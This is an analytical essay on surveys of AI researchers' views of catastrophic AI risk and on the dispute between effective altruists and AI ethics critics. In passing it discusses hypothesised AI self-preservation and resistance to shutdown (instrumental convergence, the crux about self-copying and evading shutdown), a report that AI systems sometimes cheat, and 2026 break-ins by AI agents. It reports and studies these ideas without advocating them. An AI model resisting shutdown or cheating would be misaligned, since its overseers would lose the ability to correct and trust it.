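In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team assigned each of the 3,718 answers to up to three of 51 categories.

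| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Damage to the environment | 1.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the low figure for existential risk to counter AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

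But a researcher's top worry doesn't show which other risks they believe in. If 100 researchers all saw a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe but worried slightly more about misinformation, none of them would name the catastrophe, and the survey would record 0% concern about it. Similarly, only 4.5% of answers mentioned bias, which doesn't show that the other researchers think biased systems don't exist.

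*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the threshold was far below extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts also chose their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them, so most left out a danger that the panel as a whole considered a serious threat.

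The 3% also depends on how the UCL team defined its categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Adding that category and a small one for human disempowerment raises the share to at most 8.4% (less if some answers belonged to more than one category), which is close to the share for misinformation. But merging other categories would raise their totals too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse or overuse.

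O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender, employer, optimism, opinion of the public and belief that AGI is inevitable. About half the sample thought AGI was inevitable, and a quarter thought it was not. Among those who thought it was, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. The content explanation predicts this result, but a researcher's camp could also influence both answers.

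Researchers who expected AGI were also more likely to name privacy, a traditional concern of AI ethics (5%, compared with 2%). Some of this difference may exist only because people who don't name hype have to name something else. Even so, it doesn't suggest that researchers who expect powerful AI neglect its present harms.

The sample probably includes few people from the AI ethics camp. The team chose authors from the preprint server's sections on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language, but not from its section on computers and society, where many ethics papers appear.

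### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts has asked researchers directly for probabilities. Its 2023 survey is now three years old, but the fourth round repeated most of its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote to defend the method, gives three versions of the extinction question, each given to a random share of respondents. One asked for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another limited this to the next 100 years. The third asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome.

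The median answer in 2023 was 10% for the version of the question about control and 5% for the other two. These medians are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. But different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern. Many of the researchers who took extinction seriously must therefore also have worried about nearer harms.

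AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and an average of 18.3% for the general version of the question. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Answers varied widely, and Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the lower quartile as 1%, so at least a quarter of respondents considered such an outcome very unlikely.

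Researchers' estimates make it harder to treat worry about extinction from AI as peculiar to effective altruists. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. The median answer from more than a thousand AI researchers was also 10%, although their question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

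Respondents to the fourth survey also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. According to Portfolio, 83% thought AI-generated falsehoods such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures for authoritarian control of populations, growing inequality and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools ranged from 69% to 72%. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46%.

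Researchers in general rank these dangers in much the same order as the critics do, with many putting authoritarian control above misaligned AI. Loyalty to AI ethics can hardly explain this ranking, because AI Impacts recruited authors from six leading AI venues and left out the ethics conferences. Yet nearly half of these researchers thought misaligned AI deserved serious concern. If camp identity has an effect, it is more likely to explain why some critics call that risk science fiction than why they rank surveillance above it.

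The AI Impacts surveys also span the collapse of FTX in November 2022, which badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. The median answer to the general question was 5% in both summer 2022 and October 2023. If most researchers judged the risk by the reputation of the movement that warns about it, the scandal should have lowered their estimates. But ChatGPT came out the same month as the collapse and may have raised estimates by as much as the scandal lowered them. Many respondents may also never have connected the risk with the movement.

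Most of these answers predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October of that year. Of the respondents, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% thought it not plausible at all. The sample is small and the question is new, so the answers cannot show whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind. Most respondents still thought the main dangers came from how people might use AI.

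### Two rival surveys

The UCL team and AI Impacts have criticised each other's surveys, and each team's result suits its own outlook. O'Donovan's co-author Jack Stilgoe has complained that regulators are distracted by a "future fantasy", and AI Impacts has taken money from effective altruist donors. But readers can check most of the criticisms themselves.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future. They argue that a single probability reveals little about how uncertain a researcher is or what else worries them. The fourth survey supports their doubts about forecasting. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about occupations, they did not expect full automation until 2098. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job,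 so the 56-year gap suggests that the wording determined much of the answer.

AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. Grace argues that they are still useful because they refute a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 5% or 0.5%.

More seriously, people may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one study that Grace discusses, researchers first gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that it would not explain why so many AI researchers gave figures well above 10%.

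In the FAQ, Grace calls the UCL survey worse than her own in most relevant ways and contrasts its 4% response rate with her survey's 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%, but the three figures measure different things.

| | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 99,516 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Started or gave some answers | 7.6% | 15% | 10% |
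| Finished | 5.3% | 14% | Not reported |
| Responses analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 | 1,580 |

Grace's 4% for the UCL survey matches the share of invited people whose answers the team analysed, while her 15% for AI Impacts includes everyone who answered at least one question. Counting only people who finished, the response rates were 5.3% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts still had the higher rate, but by less than Grace's comparison implies, and its rate fell the following year.

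AI Impacts also did more to recruit people who didn't already care about the subject. Its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and it paid many respondents about $50, while the UCL team paid nothing. Grace's complaint that the UCL team did not explain how it chose whom to survey is weaker now, because the 2026 paper describes drawing the list at random from 165,226 authors.

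Camp identity could still affect who answers these surveys. AI Impacts invited people who declined its 2024 survey to say why, and 12 did. Two objected to the survey's likely effects, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down and drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". The second complaint is familiar from AI ethics, and here it was a reason for not giving a view on the risk at all.

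Refusals of this kind probably do not explain the overall result. Suppose a tenth of non-respondents refused for such reasons and all of them put the risk at zero. At a 15% response rate, they would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which in 2023 was still 5%. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed safety researchers did not produce the figure.

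Of these surveys, Grace's comes closest to testing source effects. In 2022 she sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, its Future of Humanity Institute (Nick Bostrom's research centre) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Response rates showed no clear difference by logo, but they did differ by named affiliation. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with Bostrom's institute. Grace attributes this to chance. She may be right, since she was adjusting the invitations as she went, but the same result would appear if a longtermist name put some researchers off.

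### Familiarity with the safety arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked what people who doubt the risk believe about AI. He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives five of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average rating.

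| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
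| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The first figure, 77%, appears as 78% in Field's abstract. Because 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These respondents think that others exaggerate catastrophic risks but that researchers should still worry about them. A survey that sorted respondents only into believers and sceptics would misclassify them.

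Field divides the answers into two worldviews. In one, AI is a tool that people can control and switch off, and in the other it is an agent that may resist control. This division resembles the root difference that Bristow and colleagues describe, and it concerns the technology rather than the people who warn about it. Field found it by looking for statements whose ratings rose and fell together. This method does not show that respondents form two separate groups, and many could be somewhere in between.

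Field also asked about technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the prediction that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a system designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess could both benefit from more computing power, and both would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract reports that 21% had heard of it, but his results do not support this.) Yet 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some people evidently accept the conclusion without knowing the term, so the question about it partly measures contact with the safety community, not just understanding of its arguments.

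People who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Joining a community of safety researchers could also both teach someone the term and change their opinion.

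That last possibility is important because of how Field recruited people. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety where he was also a fellow. The survey seems to have included very few of these researchers, since all nine of their average ratings are consistent with a group of seven. A few respondents who knew the terms and feared the risk could account for much of such a weak correlation.

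One part of the survey randomly assigned respondents one of four texts to read before they rated the statements again. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The warnings made no clear difference to people's opinions. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is much less exposure than years in a field.

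Field did not separate AI ethics from other academic research. He would probably have grouped a university ethics researcher with the other academics, without recording her views on effective altruism.

### Gender, minority status and politics

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 327 people in their main sample, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of an AI catastrophe simply reflected the outlook of effective altruists, a group Gebru has described as overwhelmingly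 white and male.

These groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. Respondents may also have had different dangers in mind. Someone who expects an army to trust a faulty targeting system could agree with the statement without believing that AI will escape control. People familiar with the harm that unreliable systems do to minorities might find that scenario especially plausible. If respondents were thinking of different dangers, they agreed about how much harm AI could do but not about how it would happen.

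The other surveys also show no consistent difference between men and women, so a researcher's gender is a poor guide to which camp's fears they share. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. In the UCL survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% versus 4%).

Politics might be a better guide, as Aaronson suggested. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues that collected data on political ideology from 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Bao and colleagues asked about AI's social impacts broadly, but a similar survey with a question about loss of control could test Aaronson's suggestion.

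### Disagreement that survives discussion

If sceptics reject the risk because they have heard only a caricature of it, a long discussion with people who believe in it should reduce the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this by the Forecasting Research Institute. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked together to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration.

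The two groups' estimates hardly changed. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments. This counts against the theory that unfamiliarity produces scepticism, at least among people willing to spend weeks on the subject.

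The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap. People who disagree about the year 2100 may therefore agree about most of what will happen in the next few years, which makes it hard for events to settle the dispute quickly.

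The groups disagreed less about the next 1,000 years. Over that period, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe decline in human wellbeing at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the disagreement was about timing, as the sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive more slowly and society to have longer to adapt. Rosenberg and colleagues also found signs of a difference in worldview, since each group thought the burden of proof lay with the other.

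These are disagreements about content, and they persisted among people who had agreed to take each other seriously. But Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants for their views on the risk, and superforecasters are not AI ethics researchers. The project therefore shows that someone can be deeply sceptical because of such disagreements, but it doesn't show that this is why the best-known critics are sceptical.

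### The question that is missing

To test the association explanation, a survey would have to ask the same people what they think of effective altruism, how capable they expect AI to become and how likely they think loss of control is. None of these surveys reports answers to all three questions.

A link between disliking effective altruism and doubting the risk would not show that the dislike causes the doubt, because beliefs about AI capabilities could explain both figures in a case like the following. Suppose that 20% of researchers who dislike the movement think loss of control is a serious possibility, compared with 60% of those who like it. Suppose also that, whatever researchers think of the movement, 70% of those who expect very capable AI take the risk seriously, compared with 10% of those who don't expect it. Beliefs about capabilities would then account for the whole gap if one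 in six of those who dislike the movement expected very capable AI, compared with five in six of those who like it.

If the gap remained among people with the same expectations about AI, the association explanation would become more likely. The survey would also need questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, because people who dislike effective altruism might worry less in general. Even then, the survey could not replace a randomised experiment, which nobody has run, because a person's camp may have shaped her expectations about AI.

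A survey could more easily count against the association explanation. If researchers who despised effective altruism and researchers who admired it gave similar answers about loss of control, association would explain little about those answers. AI Impacts could collect the data by inviting authors from FAccT and adding a few questions to its next survey. The question about effective altruism should come last, so that the movement's name does not influence the answers about risk.

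## People whose views cross the camps

None of those surveys asked researchers about both effective altruism and loss of control, but several well-known people have published their views on both. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the quarrel over the pause letter as a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between two groups. But identity does not always settle belief, since some people who favour effective altruism do not take catastrophic AI risk seriously and some who oppose the movement do.

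### Four combinations

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, supports effective altruism and also fears AI. A year after FTX collapsed, he published the essay *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*. He also co-wrote "AI 2027", a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligent system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued with him in public in the autumn of 2026, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at between one in five and one in three.

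Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" hold the opposite view on both questions. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and dismissed the digital minds described in the pause letter as imaginary.

Torres turned against longtermism but still fears an AI catastrophe. In 2019, before turning against the movement, Torres attacked Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* partly for its dismissal of AI risk. In a reply printed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on “Enlightenment Now”* (2019), Pinker accused Torres of trying to make a career out of such warnings. Torres went on to write the TESCREAL paper with Gebru, yet still supports a moratorium on AI research. This is better evidence than a comparison between two people, because one person's opinion of the movement reversed while the fear remained. But Torres may have acquired the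 fear through loyalty to the movement and kept it after that loyalty ended.

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, and his co-author Carla Zoe Cremer are also concerned about catastrophe and critical of effective altruism.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) says that he shares Alexander's commitment to rationality and effective altruism, "at least in their original, lower-case versions", but calls most of the AI doomsday scenarios "preposterous". He had explained his reservation about effective altruism three years earlier, in an email exchange that Hanania published in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the harshest part, in which Pinker complained that parts of the movement had "jumped the shark" from preventing malaria to seeding the galaxy with uploaded minds.

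He therefore approves of mosquito nets and disapproves of longtermism. His case counts against the idea that people reject AI risk because they dislike everything effective altruists do, but he could still be reacting against longtermists.

| | Favours effective altruism | Opposes it, or opposes longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Takes catastrophic AI risk seriously | Alexander | Torres, Kemp, Cremer |
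| Rejects most such scenarios | Pinker (the original movement only) | Bender, Gebru and their co-authors |

Doubts about the risk also circulate inside the movement. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied to critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum liked the essay and reposted it there. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the essay's demand for empirical evidence. AI ethics researchers make much the same demand, so people outside their camp can raise this objection too.

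### Kemp and Cremer

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines the study of extinction with transhumanism, longtermism and the view that a world with more happy lives is better. They objected that this approach mixes the question of how likely humanity is to die out with the question of how bad that would be. They wanted researchers to separate the two, so that someone could study the likelihood without accepting a theory about trillions of future people. They also argued that a small group with unusual values should not decide for everyone else which risks to run or which drastic precautions to take.

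Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that some of the arguments were about whether donors would stop funding them and their institutions. She proposed breaking up the large funding bodies, relying less on technology billionaires, protecting whistleblowers and giving ordinary members some control over how the movement distributes money.

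Gebru makes a similar complaint about donors, but she treats the risk as a distraction, while Kemp and Cremer want better research on it. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse, Kemp counts AI among the threats that a few powerful states and companies create. Critics who share an objection to the funding can therefore disagree about the risk. Kemp and Cremer both worked among existential-risk researchers, so neither unfamiliarity with AI safety nor loyalty to AI ethics can explain their views.

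Career choice limits what we can conclude from critics of effective altruism who study extinction risk. People who think the subject is silly rarely take jobs studying it, so these critics probably took the risk seriously from the start.

### Pinker's reasons

Pinker does not work in AI ethics, and he was dismissing AI takeover in print by 2018, so loyalty to the AI ethics camp can't explain his opinion. He set out his reasons in a Quillette interview, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*.

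Pinker thinks that people who fear AI wrongly assume that intelligence comes with a desire to dominate. He argues that the two go together in humans because natural selection is competitive, but that "motivation is independent of calculation" and a machine will pursue whatever goals people program into it. Safety researchers agree that intelligence and goals are independent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes this idea as the orthogonality thesis, on which a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Safety researchers add instrumental convergence, by which a machine could resist shutdown without wanting power for its own sake. Pinker's argument addresses the fear of a machine that desires power, but not this second claim.

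He also says that people who imagine an AI apocalypse fail to multiply the probabilities of the steps it would require. If a scenario needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its overall chance is about 3%. But there may be more than one route to disaster. With ten independent scenarios of this kind, the chance that at least one happens would be about 27%. Real scenarios share steps, since most require very capable AI, so the combined chance would be lower.

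His remaining argument is that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, so no system could become all-knowing overnight. It could not work out from first principles how to cure cancer, let alone how to outsmart eight billion people. This is a good reason to expect delays in medicine but a weaker one in computer security, where a program can try an attack, see it fail and try another within seconds.

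In his reply to the open letter, Alexander first addressed Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. He said it was enough that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later versions will improve again. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also reminded Pinker that in 2022, when GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 did not make them.

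Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his open letter. In 2019 he argued that nobody would build a machine with a single goal and no safeguards, noting that even his food processor has a safety guard. His admission about reckless releases weakens that argument, which depends on manufacturers taking obvious precautions.

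Some of Pinker's reasons match those of AI ethics critics, who also object to long chains of assumptions and to probabilities without evidence. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, objects to such probabilities in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She thinks forecasts of extinction vary so widely because "we are clueless", and suspects that the lowest ones are closest to the truth. She also argues that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008. Pinker's case does not depend on this complaint, which would be even more serious if the risk of extinction were real.

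Pinker also argues against views by pointing to who holds them. Besides his remark about Torres's career, he blamed fears of AI on the habits of a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". Alexander accused him of promoting the claim that people fear AI because they are male or live "unconventional lifestyles", though Pinker denies making personal attacks. Critics outside AI ethics evidently use this kind of argument too, and they can use it alongside reasons that don't depend on it.

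Other outsiders have different grounds for doubt. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that an escaped virus worries him far more. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse. They distrust "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, for similar reasons. Like Pinker, who made his name defending human progress, they may resist apocalyptic claims in general. Bender is not optimistic about technology, so people can reach her conclusion for different reasons.

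### Catastrophe without a takeover

Kasirzadeh thinks researchers have been wrong to treat existential risks and ethical risks as separate categories. Most discussion of existential risk is about what she calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She proposes a second type, accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

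Kasirzadeh explains the causes using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance, such as a fault in a single AI model, spreads to everything that relies on that model, and feedback makes it larger. At a tipping point, one more small shock transforms the whole system, much as glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters. She traces these effects through the economy, politics and the military. In one political feedback loop, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

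She illustrates the theory with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER" (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement). AI assistants feed people propaganda adapted to their prejudices, until public debate becomes almost impossible. Criminals take over networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories design more dangerous pathogens. Surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because they might be watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to handle.

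The perfect storm scenario doesn't require any machine to have goals of its own, so someone who fears a surveillance state but finds AI takeover absurd can accept that AI poses an existential risk. They would still not be accepting that humans might lose control of AI, so agreement about the perfect storm would not settle the original dispute.

Kasirzadeh has the harder task of showing that the collapse would be permanent, since societies have recovered from plagues, depressions and world wars. Her perfect storm scenario is also a long chain of hypothetical events, so Pinker's complaint about multiplying improbabilities applies to it too. Critics who reject a takeover scenario because it requires too many steps should hold hers to the same standard, though they can fairly point out that most of the steps in hers have already begun on a small scale.

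### Scientists who hold both concerns

Hinton wants society to confront both kinds of risk, but he treats them as separate and ranks takeover higher. In a 2023 CNN interview that Kasirzadeh cites, he said his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

Russell gives more space to the dangers that AI ethics critics accept. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) has a chapter on the misuse of AI, which covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and then one on machines that become too intelligent for people to control. He has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Pinker, who respects him as a researcher, accuses him of imagining a technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. Russell would reply that nobody yet knows how to build those safeguards for a machine more capable than its designers.

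In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio warned both that people could lose control of AI and that whoever controlled it could gain enough power to threaten democracy. He has also argued that work on catastrophic risks need not compete with work on present harms.

All three men signed the extinction statement of May 2023. *AI 14 a very good sentence* reproduces its full text, which calls for treating the risk as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not rank extinction above present harms or mention future generations, so nobody had to accept longtermism to sign it. But Russell's research centre at Berkeley had received money from the movement, including more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2016.

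The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the White House science office for much of 2022, while it was completing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, she and Seth Lazar argued that technical AI safety research cannot deal with the current or potential dangers of advanced AI on its own. Even if engineers made a system do exactly what its owner wants, the owner could still endanger the public. Lazar and Nelson wanted researchers to study AI together with the institutions that build and use it, and wanted more people to have a say in what "safe" means.

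This is an objection to how the safety field frames its problem, and someone can make it while accepting, as Lazar does, that AI could escape control. A safety researcher could accept the editorial's argument and reply that the technical work is still necessary, because good institutions would not help people who had no way to stop an AI.

### What the exceptions can prove

Because one exception is enough to refute a universal rule, Kemp and Cremer's example shows that opposing effective altruism does not determine what a person believes about catastrophe. Alexander and Pinker show that people who are both committed to the movement's original aims can disagree about AI.

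But a strong tendency can still have exceptions. Suppose that 90% of the people who oppose effective altruism reject the risk of losing control of AI, compared with 30% of those who favour it. Among 1,000 opponents, 100 would still take the risk seriously, so a writer could easily find two or three to cite as examples.

Prominent scholars are also an unusual group. Journalists notice people with surprising combinations of views, which makes such combinations look more common than they are. Famous scientists also risk less by annoying their colleagues. Cremer said that criticising her own side lost her friends, and less prominent people who fear the same may keep their doubts to themselves, which would make mixed views look rarer than they are. We can't tell from published statements which distortion is larger.

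Sorting people into four categories also hides positions in between. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* compares the AI safety community's beliefs to a religion and accuses it of an "unhealthy internal culture", but grants that existential risk "deserves some attention". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, rejects the idea of human extinction by 2030 but insists that AI brings many real risks. Whether he "takes catastrophic risk seriously" depends on the time frame and on what counts as a catastrophe.

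### Whether the risk has to be restated

Several of these people accept only descriptions of AI danger that focus on power and institutions. Kasirzadeh's scenario contains no takeover, and Kemp's account concentrates on the states and companies that create the threat. Both explanations could account for this. Restating the risk changes the claim itself, which matters if the content explanation is right. It can also remove the phrases and arguments that people associate with effective altruism, which matters if the association explanation is right.

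Two restatements help to separate these effects. Kasirzadeh keeps the movement's phrase "existential risk" but replaces the mechanism, and the other restatement describes a takeover in everyday language. If AI ethics researchers accept Kasirzadeh's version and still reject the other, they must be objecting to the mechanism.

In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the writer mocks AI researchers for trading probabilities of extinction like students in a late-night dormitory argument. But he also criticises left-leaning commentators who had reflexively dismissed the recent warnings as more industry propaganda. He says companies are developing a technology that acts far faster than people can, often does things its makers did not intend, and sometimes cheats. The danger he describes is close to an early form of loss of control, though he gives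 no probabilities and does not talk of doom.

If many critics accepted this description and rejected the usual one, that would support the association explanation but would not prove it. The writer has a reason to object to the probabilities, since he thinks nobody has a basis for them. He also accepted a claim that falls well short of extinction, and restated claims are often weaker than the originals.

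Other outsiders mainly accept the risk that people will use AI to do harm. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* says that the argument that AI will cause extinction is vague and that AI companies have a financial interest in seeming powerful. It takes seriously the use of AI by Iran to attack American ships and by China to watch the Uyghurs, and it accepts that a rogue system could cause "unexpected mischief". The Breakthrough Journal writers see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in acted of their own volition, but stress that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

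These two descriptions have different implications for policy. If the danger comes from who owns AI, governments can reduce it by regulating companies, breaking them up or putting systems under public control. But if nobody can reliably stop a very capable system, moving it to a better owner will not help. Critics who are won over by a restatement that leaves out this second possibility have accepted a different claim from the original.

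### Proposals to join the concerns

Researchers were trying to connect the two sets of concerns before the open letters of 2023. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, called the division into two camps a mistake. Decisions about today's systems establish habits, laws and institutions that affect what people can do about later ones. For example, a regulator that learns to inspect hiring software may be better prepared to inspect more dangerous systems.

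In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term". They argued that it combines four separate questions: whether the research concerns present AI capabilities or much more advanced ones, whether it looks at immediate or distant effects, whether the danger is well understood or speculative, and how extreme the harm would be.

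Their distinctions help identify what the critics disagree about. A permanent surveillance state and an AI takeover are both distant and extreme, and they differ mainly on the first question, which is what capabilities they require.

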